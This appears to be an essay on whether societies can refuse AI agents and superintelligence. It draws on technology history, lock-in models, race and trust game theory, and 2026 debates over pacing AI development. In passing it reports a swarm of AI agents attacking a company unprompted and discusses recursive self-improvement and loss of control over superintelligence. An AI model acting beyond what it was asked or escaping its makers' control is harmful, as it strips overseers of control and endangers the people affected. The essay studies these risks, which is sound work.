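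The air tyre also had an uneven start. Its makers offered it in the late 1880s as a way to reduce vibration, which racing cyclists didn't see as a problem, and many people laughed at it. When riders with air tyres began winning races, racing cyclists adopted the tyre as a way to go faster. The argument ended because this group had redefined what the tyre was for. The low-wheeled safety bicycle took shape over about twenty years and became known simply as "the bicycle".

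The case is strong evidence against the view that engineering alone settles a design, but weaker evidence for the opt-out thesis. The high-wheeler almost vanished, which shows that a whole class of machine can disappear, but it did so because most customers preferred something else. Nobody had to keep it away from people who badly wanted it. Winner objected more broadly in 1993 that this method follows the groups who took part in shaping a technology and overlooks those who had no say. People who wanted no bicycles on their roads had no favourite design, so they hardly appear in the story.

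The philosopher Andrew Feenberg returned attention to power. He argued that several designs usually meet the technical requirements, and that the choice among them follows social values, which engineers then write into specifications. Boilers on American steamboats began exploding in 1816. Engineers soon knew how to make safer ones, but Congress did not impose effective standards until 1852, after explosions had killed thousands of people. Later engineers regarded thick walls and safety valves as part of what a boiler is, and no longer saw the political fight behind them.

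The boiler law regulated design and also banned a class of boiler, which illustrates how the two theses overlap. An approval step before an agent spends money might have a similar history. Companies may resent it as an inconvenience now and in thirty years consider an agent without it defective. Feenberg's examples support the view that laws can change what a technology is, even against commercial resistance, but they don't show that the United States could have done without steamboats.

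### Why early choices are easier

Thomas Hughes, a historian of electric power, thought that determinists and constructivists had each described a different stage in a technology's life. A young system is open to influence from society. As it grows, it acquires trained staff, factories, investors, laws and customers, and begins to influence society more than society influences it. Hughes called this momentum. For example, during the First World War, the American government began building a dam at Muscle Shoals in Alabama to supply power for making explosives. The war ended before the dam was ready, and politicians spent years looking for another use for it before it became part of a programme to develop the Tennessee Valley.

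Hughes thought that people could redirect even a mature system, despite its momentum, if enough of its parts came under pressure at once, as when oil shortages and new regulations made American carmakers change their products in the 1970s. On his account, the best time to refuse AI agents is before businesses have rebuilt their procedures around them. That time may already have passed for agents that write software but has not passed for superintelligence, although the data centres, staff and investors behind today's agents would also help to build it.

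In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a drawback of acting early. While a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, changing it is expensive and slow. In one of his examples, British officials who studied the motor car in the early twentieth century worried mostly about the dust it threw up from the roads, so a ban based on their main worry would have been for the wrong reason.

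Collingridge still thought control was possible, and he advised people who must decide in ignorance to prefer choices whose mistakes they can find and correct cheaply. His advice gives some support to refusing a technology, or at least delaying it, because a country can usually adopt a technology ten years late but may struggle to give it up after reorganising around it. But delay also harms people, as Bostrom's calculation about delayed cures shows. And people who refuse agents because of what they might do in 2040 risk being as wrong about the future as the officials who worried about dust.

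The economist W. Brian Arthur worked out in 1989 how early choices can become binding even if nobody intends it. In his model, technologies A and B compete, and each becomes more useful as more people adopt it, perhaps because users can share software or find someone to do repairs. People arrive one at a time in random order and take whichever option is worth more to them at that moment. Suppose half of them value A at 10 and B at 8, plus 0.1 for every earlier adopter of each. If *a* people have already chosen A and *b* have chosen B, someone in this half picks A as long as

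10 + 0.1*a* > 8 + 0.1*b*, that is, as long as *b* − *a* < 20.

Half of the adopters prefer technology A, but they choose B once it leads by more than 20 adopters. The other half prefer B and switch to A once A leads by more than 20. When the rival leads by exactly 20, the two technologies are worth the same to them. At first everyone follows their own taste, so the lead goes up or down by one with each arrival, like a running count of heads minus tails. If people stay with their favourite in a tie, one technology must eventually get 21 ahead, which takes 441 adopters on average (21 squared). From then on everyone picks the leader. This is lock-in, a state in which past adoption of a technology makes changing to a rival not worthwhile.

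Undoing the result costs more as the lead grows. If B is ahead by *L*, a government that wants to win back someone who prefers A must offer a subsidy of more than 0.1*L* − 2. The subsidy must exceed 1 when the lead is 30 and 18 when it is 200. The winner need not be the better technology. In another of Arthur's examples, everyone has the same tastes, and A starts at 10 and gains 0.1 per adopter, while B starts at 4 and gains 0.3. The first person takes A, and so does everyone after. If they had all taken B instead, it would have been worth more than A with the same number of adopters once that number passed 30. At 100 adopters, B would have been worth 34, compared with 20 for A.

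Arthur's model does not let people refuse both technologies, but that option is easy to add. For example, a woman who values having neither at 12, and A at 10 plus 0.1 per earlier adopter, will refuse A while fewer than 20 people have adopted it and take it once more than 20 have. She will give in sooner if A's popularity also makes life harder for those without it, for instance because shops close their telephone lines once most customers send agents. So refusals by separate individuals tend to weaken as a technology spreads. The model is much less useful for predicting the effect of a law that binds everyone from the start, because all its adopters choose alone.

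The standard example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. Paul David, an economic historian, argued in 1985 that a layout August Dvorak designed in the 1930s was faster, and that QWERTY had survived only because typists had learned it and offices had bought it. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found that the best-known evidence for Dvorak's layout came from a seriously flawed wartime Navy study, in which Dvorak had probably taken part. A more careful government test in 1956 gave no reason to retrain typists. They also argued that QWERTY had beaten many rivals in its early years, and that if a much better layout existed, somebody could make money by helping people switch.

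Liebowitz and Margolis's objection weakens the claim that markets get stuck with bad technologies more than the claim that switching is difficult, since almost everyone still types on QWERTY. It suggests that people can escape lock-in if the gain is large enough. But their argument relies on the profit motive, which favours replacing one product with another. A company can make money by selling a safer agent, but it is hard to see who would make any by selling the absence of agents. If they are right, a society has less reason to fear being stuck with a bad design, but it still can't count on the market to bring back a world without agents.

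### Dafoe's account of competition

Hughes and Arthur explain why a technology is hard to remove once people have adopted it, but not why societies so often adopt technologies they dislike. The political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed an answer in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). He later founded the Centre for the Governance of AI and now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, which builds AI agents.

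Dafoe complained that scholars used "technological determinism" mainly as an insult for views that nobody held. He used the term for a family of claims that give more weight than usual to technology's independence and its effects on society. In a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he described the main ones. The last column of the table shows what each would mean for refusal.

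| Kind of claim | What steers technology | Example | If true, refusal is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technological politics | People who build their aims into things | Straight boulevards in Paris, which helped cavalry reach riots | Open to whoever holds power |
| Momentum | Past investment | American cities that spread out around the car | Easiest early |
| Drift | Nobody, since the consequences surprise everyone | Winner's picture of societies tossed about by side effects | Possible, but largely a guess |
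| Military and economic selection | Competition between groups | Japan's rush to modernise in the nineteenth century | Hard wherever the technology gives an advantage |

Dafoe then set out scope conditions, the circumstances in which each kind of claim holds. The main one is scale. A sociologist who spends a year inside a company sees people arguing, changing their minds and abandoning prototypes. A historian who looks at two thousand years sees increases in the speed of transport, the height of buildings and the energy people can command. Both can be right, and Dafoe thinks the constructivists' only mistake was to dismiss the large patterns, which their methods could not detect.

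Broad historical patterns are limited evidence about any single technology. If a society refused one fast vehicle and built another, its top speed would still rise, so the trend is evidence that powerful technologies keep arriving but not that every one of them does. Dafoe makes a more specific argument about AI. Researchers knew how to train neural networks long before computing was cheap enough to make the method useful. Once it was, almost any doctoral student could experiment, so somebody was likely to make the breakthrough. This supports Heilbroner, but it also identifies something governments could control. If cheap computing makes an invention likely, expensive or restricted computing should delay it.

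The core of the 2015 article is a mechanism that would produce such patterns without giving technology a will of its own. It works like natural selection:

1. Groups differ in the technologies they use and in how they organise themselves around them.
2. Some of these combinations bring more wealth or military strength.
3. The groups that have them put pressure on the others, through trade, conquest or the threat of it.
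4. The others copy them or lose resources and influence.
5. Over time the advantageous combinations spread, whether or not most people wanted them.

Dafoe summarized the argument for 80,000 Hours. An older generation of historians had said that technology merely opens a door, and he added that "it's military economic competition that forces us through." The argument depends most on its fifth step. Farming seems to have made the typical person less healthy for thousands of years, and it spread anyway. If Dafoe is right, showing that AI agents make people's lives worse would not be enough to stop the agents from spreading.

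Japan is the clearest example. Its rulers had limited foreign trade and some technologies for more than two centuries when American steam warships arrived in 1853 and forced the country to open its ports. Within fifteen years a new government had taken power and begun to industrialise rapidly. China under the Qing dynasty faced comparable pressure and did much worse. In *Best Practices and Elite Belief*, Haym and Motin (2025) ask why Japan succeeded in modernising its state and China failed. The contrast shows that pressure doesn't determine how each country responds. This is consistent with Dafoe's argument, since selection requires only that societies that fail to adapt lose ground, as China did. The philosopher Christopher Bertram makes a similar, suitably cautious claim in *International Competition in Historical Materialism*, where he writes that more advanced technology raises a society's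 *chance* of surviving conflict.

This selection mechanism works only under three conditions. First, at least one group must have the technology, so competition can't select something that nobody has built. Second, the technology must give its users an advantage before it does damage, and a superintelligence that escaped its makers at once would give them none. Third, competition must be harsh enough to punish those who abstain, and treaties between rival states can sometimes soften it. Selection puts little pressure on a country that keeps human judges, but a lot on one that forgoes agents in weapons research while its enemies use them.

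The historian Alex Roland accepts the image of the door but draws the opposite lesson from it in a book on war and technology. Jedlička (2026) uses the book in *Why do we need social singularity?* to argue against determinism in forecasts about AI. In Roland's view, people choose once when they open the door by inventing something, and again when they decide whether to go through it. Dafoe's reply concerns the second choice, because his account starts after a new technology has appeared. Ordinary AI agents already exist, but superintelligence does not, and building it would probably take vast data centres that only a few companies and states can afford. Refusal therefore has its best chance at the first choice. But competition affects that choice too. As Jedlička observes, people who want to go through a door can hire others to open it, and governments have paid for military research on that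 basis since the Second World War.

Jedlička criticises a group of recent scenarios in which people gradually lose control of their institutions to AI systems. He objects that in these scenarios each loss of control leads to another, and hardly anyone strikes, protests or votes for a party that promises to stop it. He expects serious conflict over AI, perhaps before the most advanced systems exist. That seems plausible, and it is a fair criticism of forecasts that leave politics out. But showing that people will resist doesn't refute the determinist's claim that resistance tends to fail. To answer Dafoe, Jedlička would need cases in which resistance succeeded even though competitors gained from the technology.

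### Bostrom's completion conjecture

Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture is that if scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease", humanity will obtain all important basic capabilities that some possible technology could provide. Readers who overlook the condition can easily take the conjecture as proof that AI agents, and eventually superintelligence, are inevitable.

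The conjecture is that if efforts continue, the capabilities will come. It doesn't show that efforts will continue, so it can't by itself show that the capabilities will come. If "efforts" means efforts towards the capability in question, a successful worldwide ban on developing superintelligence would end those efforts, and the conjecture would no longer apply. Using it to prove that such a ban must fail would be circular, because the proof would have to assume that efforts continue despite the ban.

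A defender of inevitability could read the condition more broadly, so that it holds as long as research in general continues. The conjecture would then imply that no society could permanently end research in one field while continuing it in others. This is partly plausible, because progress elsewhere can make forbidden work easier, as cheaper chips make it easier to train AI models in secret. But the conjecture is then very close to the strong design-only thesis, so it can't be independent evidence for that thesis. Bostrom finds the conjecture plausible but does not claim to have proved it.

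Even if the claim is true on the broad reading, it doesn't specify when a capability will arrive. It would hold if superintelligence arrived in 2900 rather than 2030, and people alive now might consider a delay that long an effective refusal. The claim also concerns what humanity *can* do, and being able to build autonomous agents doesn't commit anyone to using them. Bostrom has used the idea to argue for influencing the order in which technologies arrive, by slowing the dangerous ones and speeding up those that protect against them. That would make little sense if the timetable were fixed.

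### Belief in inevitability as a cause

A technology may also become hard to refuse because people believe it is. Jedlička cites the example of a solvent bank that fails because its customers expect it to fail and withdraw their money. Similarly, investors who are sure that agents will transform every business pay for data centres, and managers who expect their rivals to use agents buy them too. Each group then cites the other's spending as proof that it was right.

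Governments may do the same. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) describes an earlier study by Bareis and Katzenbach of AI policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. All four countries presented AI as inevitable and disruptive. Bareis and Katzenbach saw this as a kind of lock-in, because investments already made have to produce a return and politicians have to keep their promises. Unlike the lock-in Arthur described, this kind can begin before anyone has adopted the technology.

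Oldenburg and Papyshev compare a text by MIRI, the research group behind the draft treaty on superintelligence, with one by the investor Marc Andreessen and one by DAIR, an institute that studies present harms from AI. They argue that all three camps treat AI's path as fixed, which narrows the range of policies people consider. This description fits Andreessen best. MIRI predicts disaster *if* someone builds superintelligence and asks governments to prevent that, which would be pointless if superintelligence were certain to arrive. DAIR, by Oldenburg and Papyshev's own account, wants communities to be able to refuse harmful systems. With only one text per camp, the comparison can't show how common fatalism is, but it does show how easily people can turn a conditional warning into a prophecy when they repeat it.

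The complaint is older than current AI. In remarks at a 1979 conference, printed in the same issue of Daedalus as Winner's essay, Weizenbaum said that the main argument for widespread computerisation was that society had grown too complex to function without it. He suspected that much of this complexity was incoherence, which computers would not cure. Dotson (2015) likewise treats the belief that certain technologies are unavoidable as a political problem, and connects it with Silicon Valley's demand for "permissionless innovation", the freedom to launch products without asking anyone first.

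Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that he had heard this criticism of talk about advanced AI, and answered that giving people a naive picture of what they can change doesn't help them. He said they should put their effort where its effects will last and avoid places where the system will counteract it just as strongly. This advice is sensible if people know which places those are. People who wrongly think refusal is possible waste their campaign, while those who wrongly think it impossible never start one, and so produce no evidence that they were mistaken. Dafoe's employer also gains if governments conclude that AI can only be steered. This doesn't make his argument wrong, but it is a reason to want evidence on each class of system and not just on technology in general.

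### Are artificial moral agents inevitable?

Philosophers who work on machine ethics have had this argument about artificial moral agents, which are machines that weigh moral considerations themselves when deciding what to do. An example would be a care robot that has to choose between respecting a patient's refusal of medicine and alerting a nurse. Most AI agents on sale are not designed as moral agents in any strong sense, though many act in situations where people can get hurt.

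In *Moral Machines* (2009), Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen argued for building artificial moral agents, machines with some capacity to recognise and respond to what matters morally. They expected companies to put increasingly independent systems into hospitals, homes and traffic, where designers could not foresee every situation. They therefore considered artificial moral agents necessary and, in a weak sense, inevitable. The claim of inevitability rests on their forecast about companies and customers. They concluded that if independent machines are coming, people should design them with some moral capacity.

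In *Un-making Artificial Moral Agents* (2008), Deborah Johnson and Keith Miller made a different argument against inevitability, using Pinch and Bijker's concept of interpretive flexibility. They treated the dispute as a struggle over what independent computer systems mean, like the one between cyclists and their critics over the high-wheeler. They argued that technical progress can't by itself turn a computer into a moral agent, because people decide how to describe it and whom to hold responsible. They wanted descriptions that keep such systems tied to the humans who make and deploy them. A society can follow this advice whatever engineers invent. However, this only denies the systems the status of moral agents. It doesn't keep them out of use, and a care robot that everyone calls a tool can still give a patient the wrong dose.

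Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins went further in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2019). They examined the usual reasons for building these machines, including inevitability, the prevention of harm and public trust, and found none good enough. Against inevitability, they argued that working in a morally sensitive place doesn't make something a moral agent. A therapy dog works in a hospital, but nobody gives it moral decisions to make. Robots could also work there under limits, while staff made the moral decisions and ordinary safety engineering prevented injuries. They put the burden of proof on those who want artificial moral agents, and held that developers should not keep making them for sale until someone had met it.

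That is a full refusal of one class of system, and it still allows many other robots. It works only if people can separate safety from moral judgement. A robot lawnmower that stops when it touches a foot needs no moral judgement. But a care robot may have to either break a promise of privacy or leave a confused patient alone. Neither option is simply safe, and if the robot can't reach a nurse, it will do one or the other.

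In their reply, *Making Moral Machines* (2021), Paul Formosa and Malcolm Ryan argued that machines will need moral skills to work properly in richer social situations, and that there are strong reasons to keep developing those skills responsibly. Keeping machines out of all such situations would mean giving up many useful ones. Formosa and Ryan also thought that blanket arguments had harmed the debate, and preferred to ask which sort of artificial moral agent is acceptable, in what setting and for what purpose. A society that took this approach could accept some agents, with limits, on a hospital ward at night and still refuse all of them in judging court cases or controlling missiles.

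## The argument that competition rules out refusal

A hospital that keeps robots out of moral decisions has little to fear from another hospital that lets them in. Governments and AI companies often think their position is different, because they expect that if they don't build a system, a rival will build it and gain money or military power at their expense. Dafoe used this kind of competitive pressure to explain which technologies spread over centuries. Others now use it to argue that a handful of companies and two governments can't refuse highly capable AI agents, even if all of them would like to.

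### The argument in five steps

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In January 2026 he published *The Adolescence of Technology*, in which, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported, he warned of damage to civilisation unless people intervene quickly and wisely. The essay is about what he calls powerful AI, a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields that can complete a task lasting weeks by itself, which makes it an agent. Most of the essay describes dangers, but near the end Amodei calls stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable".

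His reasons are mostly about other people. The recipe for powerful AI is so simple, he writes, that it almost emerges by itself from enough data and computation. If one company doesn't build it, others will do so nearly as fast. If every company in the democratic countries stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on, and he sees no way to enforce an agreement on them. In its strongest form the argument runs as follows:

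1. Highly capable agents bring large economic and military gains.
2. Several companies and states can build them.
3. None of these can verify that the others are abstaining.
4. Whoever abstains while others build loses.
5. So no one abstains.

Step 5 doesn't quite follow. Step 4 covers what a country should do if its rivals build. If the rivals would hold back too, the choice depends on whether building alone is better than nobody building, and the first four steps don't settle that. Lack of verification fills the gap only if each country assumes that rivals it can't check will build.

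### Two states and a shared risk

A simple game shows why the missing step matters. Two states each decide once, without knowing the other's decision, whether to build a highly capable agent. If neither builds, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one builds, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both build, each gets 2. If at least one builds, there is also a probability *p* of a disaster that reduces both payoffs by 10.

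| | Rival refrains | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| State refrains | 3 for each | −10*p* for the state, 5 − 10*p* for the rival |
| State builds | 5 − 10*p* for the state, −10*p* for the rival | 2 − 10*p* for each |

If the rival builds, the state does better by 2 if it builds too, however large *p* is, because it would suffer the disaster either way. If the rival refrains, building is worth 5 − 10*p* and refraining is worth 3, so building is better only when *p* is below 0.2.

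Below 0.2, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better by building whatever the other does, and both end up with less than the 3 they would each get from mutual restraint, so the argument from competition is correct. Above 0.2, mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium, a pair of choices that neither side would want to change alone. Mutual building is still an equilibrium too, so each state wants to refrain if the other will but has to trust it to do so.

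The states need less trust in each other when the danger is greater. Let *q* be one state's estimate of the probability that its rival will refrain. Refraining is the better bet when *q* is greater than 0.2/*p*. At a 25 percent risk of disaster, a state has to be more than 80 percent sure that its rival will refrain, and at a 40 percent risk, more than 50 percent sure.

The 0.2 threshold comes from invented payoffs. The general question is whether the expected loss from disaster exceeds what a state gains by breaking ranks, here 2 points. If the loss from disaster were 20 points instead of 10, the threshold would fall to a risk of 10 percent. Those who call the competition argument obvious and those who call it absurd may just disagree about these two numbers.

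The game also simplifies in ways that affect the answer:

- There are only two states, equally able to build, and each acts like a single person.
- They choose once and can't react to each other later.
- They can only build or refrain, with no option of building more carefully.
- They agree on how likely and how bad a disaster would be.
- A second builder adds nothing to the risk.

The last assumption favors racing. If each builder instead runs its own separate risk *p*, joining a race makes disaster more likely, and for any *p* between about 0.28 and 0.72 a state does better to stay out even if its rival builds. Above 0.72, disaster is already so likely that one more builder makes little difference. Assuming only two states, on the other hand, favors restraint. With five rivals instead of one, and a 40 percent risk, a state would have to be about 87 percent sure that each rival would not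 build to have an even chance that none would.

Most agents on sale today, such as programs that book flights, fall well below the threshold because nobody expects them to kill everyone. But step 4 is weak for such agents, because a country loses little to its rivals by doing without them. The argument from competition is strongest for systems that give a large advantage and that governments consider fairly safe. It is weaker for superintelligence if governments believe the warnings about it.

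### What the race models add

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published the best-known model of an AI race, *Racing to the Precipice*, in 2016. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes how the model works. Each competitor has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. Safety slows a competitor down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. A disaster leaves everyone with 0.

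If a safe win is worth 1 to a competitor, a rival's safe win is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* measures how much the competitors dislike losing to each other. The leader is ahead by *d* and chooses safety *s*, the probability of avoiding disaster. The second-placed competitor can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *d*. This benefits it if *s* − *d* is more than *s*(1 − *e*), or *s* is greater than *d*/*e*. The leader therefore has to keep its safety at or below *d*/*e* to avoid being overtaken. With a lead of 0.3 and *e* = 1, where a rival's win is worth nothing, safety is at most 0.3 and the chance of disaster is at least 70 percent. If losing is only half as bad (*e* = 0.5), the same lead allows safety of 0.6.

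This model explains why close races between enemies are dangerous, but it can't show that refusal is impossible, because it doesn't include refusal as an option. Competitors choose only how carefully to build, and one of them always finishes. The model also treats disaster as no worse than losing to a bitter enemy. In the two-state game, disaster can be much worse than losing, so restraint is sometimes the better choice.

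In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) changed both features. In their model, two states choose between racing towards superintelligence and pausing. A state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of catastrophe, and the harm from catastrophe can be any multiple of the value of a safe win. They find four possible outcomes: both states pause, both race, both would pause if they trusted each other, or the leader pauses while the laggard races. The table applies their formulas to two equally capable states.

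| Conditions | Both race if catastrophe costs less than | Both pause, even without trust, if it costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, little uncertainty about what it takes to win | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Winner's advantage 30 percent smaller, little uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |

When the harm from catastrophe falls between the two figures in a row, the outcome depends on trust. A figure of 1.6 means that catastrophe is 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. If human extinction is many times as bad as winning is good, the model implies that a moratorium is in each state's interest. But the model's inputs are judgements. Roussel and colleagues chose the 15 percent figure after looking at surveys of researchers, in which large minorities gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. The paper has not been peer reviewed,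 and Aguirre and one co-author belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for the policy the paper supports.

A more important limit is that in this model the "moratorium" is only a delay for safety. A state that pauses can still win, and does so safely. If both pause, one of them eventually gets a safe superintelligence. Even a successful moratorium would therefore fit the design-only thesis.

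*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the bleaker result that players who fear coming second race on however large the shared catastrophe is, contrary to the common intuition that a large enough disaster must eventually deter them. In the simple game, this can happen because a state that is sure its rival will build faces the disaster whether or not it builds too, so the disaster cancels out of its calculation. The models therefore differ less in their arithmetic than in whether each side can come to expect restraint from the other.

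### Trust, inspectors and chips

Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that people worried about AI had dismissed the idea of slowing it before anyone had seriously looked into it. She questioned whether the situation was an arms race. If a technology is likely to kill the people who build it, they have no strong incentive to build it first, and a country that understands this has a good reason to explain it to its rivals. She also pointed out that many measures short of a worldwide ban could each slow development somewhat. Her argument is strongest against the assumption that rivals must stay ignorant of the danger, and weaker when rivals have heard the warnings and think them exaggerated.

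Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the main reason given for racing to build superintelligence is also a reason not to. Supporters of a race say that the first state to have superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, enough to defeat even a nuclear power. But that would give rivals reason to attack the project before it was finished, and losing control of such a system would threaten the state that built it. The few people in charge of it would also have a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens, so a race meant to defend democracy could undermine it. A race to a less decisive technology would be safer, but there would also be less harm in coming second.

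They conclude that the situation is a trust dilemma. In their illustrative payoffs, two states get 10 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table, read in the usual order, gives the 2 to the cooperating state, which contradicts their explanation and is presumably a slip.) With these payoffs, a state should cooperate if it thinks the chance of its rival cooperating is greater than one in nine, so verification can be far from perfect.

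Katzke and Futerman show how a cautious state can still decide to build. In their example, the United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of its superintelligence if it builds one, and that there is a 20 percent chance China will build one if it abstains. It considers these outcomes equally bad, so it builds. This decision depends mostly on the 10 percent estimate, though better verification would help by lowering the 20 percent estimate.

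How well inspectors could verify restraint depends on what they have to find. Katzke and Futerman cite arms control research suggesting that treaties work best when a technology's military uses are easy to tell from its civilian ones and it is not yet integrated into the economy. They think AI in general meets neither condition, so an agreement to give up all AI agents would probably fail. They are more hopeful about restraining superintelligence, which would need very large data centres that satellites can see.

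The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* raises the good objection that, from outside, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks like one where it is answering questions about recipes. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water but allowed them underground, where other countries could not detect them from a distance. By that precedent, states could agree to limit the number of large data centres more easily than to limit what happens inside them. But companies already need large data centres to serve ordinary customers, so inspectors would have to go inside, and governments fear that inspectors who can see enough to confirm compliance can also see military secrets. Katzke and Futerman suggest using separate buildings for training and for serving customers. They admit that the problem gets harder if developers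 learn to spread training over many sites or to do it with much less computation.

Control of chips is a reply to steps 2 and 3 together, and Amodei relies on it. He wants democratic countries to deny authoritarian ones chips and the machines that make them, which would give the democracies a few years' lead that they could use to build more carefully. This is hard to reconcile with his statement that no meaningful enforcement mechanism exists. If a few countries can keep chips from their rivals, they can hold those rivals back, at least for a time. They could also use that time to refrain from building. But chip controls can't stop the countries that own the supply, which have to decide for themselves whether to stop.

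Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) add in *Against racing to AGI* that a state is more likely to race if it sees its rival racing. In the two-state game, *q* therefore depends partly on a state's own actions. A government that announces a national project to be the first to build superintelligence gives its rival a reason not to trust it.

### Saying that nobody can stop

Similar reasoning applies to what company leaders say. In the game with a 40 percent risk, a government refrains if it is 60 percent confident that its rival will also refrain, and builds if it is only 40 percent confident. A well-known executive who says publicly that the rival will never stop could lower a government's confidence enough that it builds. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), objected that Amodei in effect affirmed his own commitment to racing by saying flatly that others would go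 ahead regardless.

In the same essay, Amodei calls the belief that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". He then writes that powerful AI was probably inevitable from the moment humanity invented the transistor, or perhaps from when it learned to control fire. If the first belief is self-fulfilling because it discourages people from preventing doom, the second should likewise discourage them from refusing AI.

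Amodei could still be right, since a forecast can help bring about an event that would have happened anyway, and Chinese planners probably don't take their plans from an American executive's essays. The charge is stronger when applied to companies within one country. Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because regulation determines which uses of a technology are profitable. A government can end a race between its own companies by passing a law that binds all of them. Amodei accepts this too, saying that a common legal framework can handle the race within democracies. His argument therefore rules out refusal by a single company and, at most, by a single country or bloc.

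### Amodei's turn to pacing

By September 2026 Amodei had changed his mind about slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he wrote that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. His second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. Employees of AI companies had already published an open letter on pacing in July, which his essay links to.

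The aim of pacing, he explained, is to give companies time to make each generation of models safe and to let outsiders confirm that they have done so. His plan had three parts:

- Companies give independent evaluators lasting access to their work, much like that of an employee. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law would otherwise forbid such agreements.
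- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

In January he had called substantial slowing untenable. The facts he cited about rivals had changed little by September. There were still several companies, China was still building, and no treaty had appeared. But his estimate of the danger, *p* in the game, had gone up, and he now thought it worth looking for ways to build trust. He also said that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the safety of agents, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. That is a reason to think slowing is more useful than before, but not that it is more feasible.

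Amodei is more cautious about China. According to The Indian Express, he opposes a slowdown by American companies alone and wants tighter controls on chips. He would start with narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons, and later move to a shared limit on recursive self-improvement. He thinks a full global pause is unlikely because it would be extremely hard to verify. He also expects that a wider American lead over the next three to five years would make limits easier to negotiate.

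The New Indian Express sees a tension in the essay's call for the United States to both slow down and increase its lead. It compares the plan to the case in Roussel and colleagues' model where the leader pauses and the laggard races. It points out that the laggard in that model stops because it becomes more afraid of catastrophe, not because it lacks chips.

The formulas bear this out, but they also partly support Amodei's position. In a winner-takes-all race with little uncertainty, a laggard that would have a 10 percent chance of winning if both sides were equally careful can raise that chance to about 33 percent by racing while the leader pauses. If chip controls have cut its starting chance to 1 percent, racing raises it to only about 4 percent. The laggard still races, but it probably loses, so its recklessness matters much less. A leader with a large enough lead can therefore be careful,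 but it can't refuse altogether on these terms, because a laggard that keeps working will eventually catch up with a leader that has stopped for good.

### Washington and Beijing

The heads of several rival companies backed the September essay within days. Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company would also admit independent evaluators. Elon Musk agreed in principle, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he expected research to continue and thought companies could at most hold back releases.

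The governments were much cooler toward the plan. The New Indian Express reports that President Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" and said that whoever wins AI wins. His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that nothing else would matter if China took the lead. The Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper quoted in Alberto Romero's newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, described the plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI and keep it out of global governance. Each side's comments gave the other some reason to expect a race. Trump's and Bessent's remarks also amount to a claim that the winner takes everything, the condition that leaves the least room for a moratorium in the model by Roussel and colleagues.

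Even so, in late September, around a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the two governments set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and agreed to hold further discussions. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Neither step involves a commitment to refrain from building, but both could make it easier to know what others are doing, which is the part of the competition argument that diplomacy can most easily change.

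Roussel and colleagues believe that governments increasingly see losing control of AI as damaging, and so are moving towards conditions in which a moratorium would make sense. Their evidence includes the 2023 open letter, President Biden's executive order on AI safety and the safety institutes that several countries founded. But Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, and Amodei wrote in January 2026 that the political mood had swung from AI's risks to its opportunities. Official opinion seems to follow events and elections, so governments could later abandon a moratorium that depends on it.

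### Speed limits and voluntary pauses

At the end of November Amodei moved from a plan to proposed laws. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build it first, its benefits are great, and he believes that people can build it safely. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, summarises the five rules that he wants for companies at or near the frontier:

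- They assess the risks whenever they begin to train a frontier model or to use one internally.
- Government or licensed testers examine the models and can block both release and internal training.
- Independent evaluators work inside the companies.
- Companies wait before they use a much more capable model to improve the next one.
- Thresholds block the training or deployment of models whose safety has not kept up with their capabilities.

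Only the fourth rule is purely about speed. The second and fifth would let a state forbid a particular model, possibly for a long time if its maker couldn't meet the standard. Such pacing is a third option between refusing agents and merely choosing how to build them. It permanently bans no class of system, but it allows refusal whenever safety falls behind. How much it would restrain anyone depends on who sets the thresholds and whether they keep to them when a rival is close.

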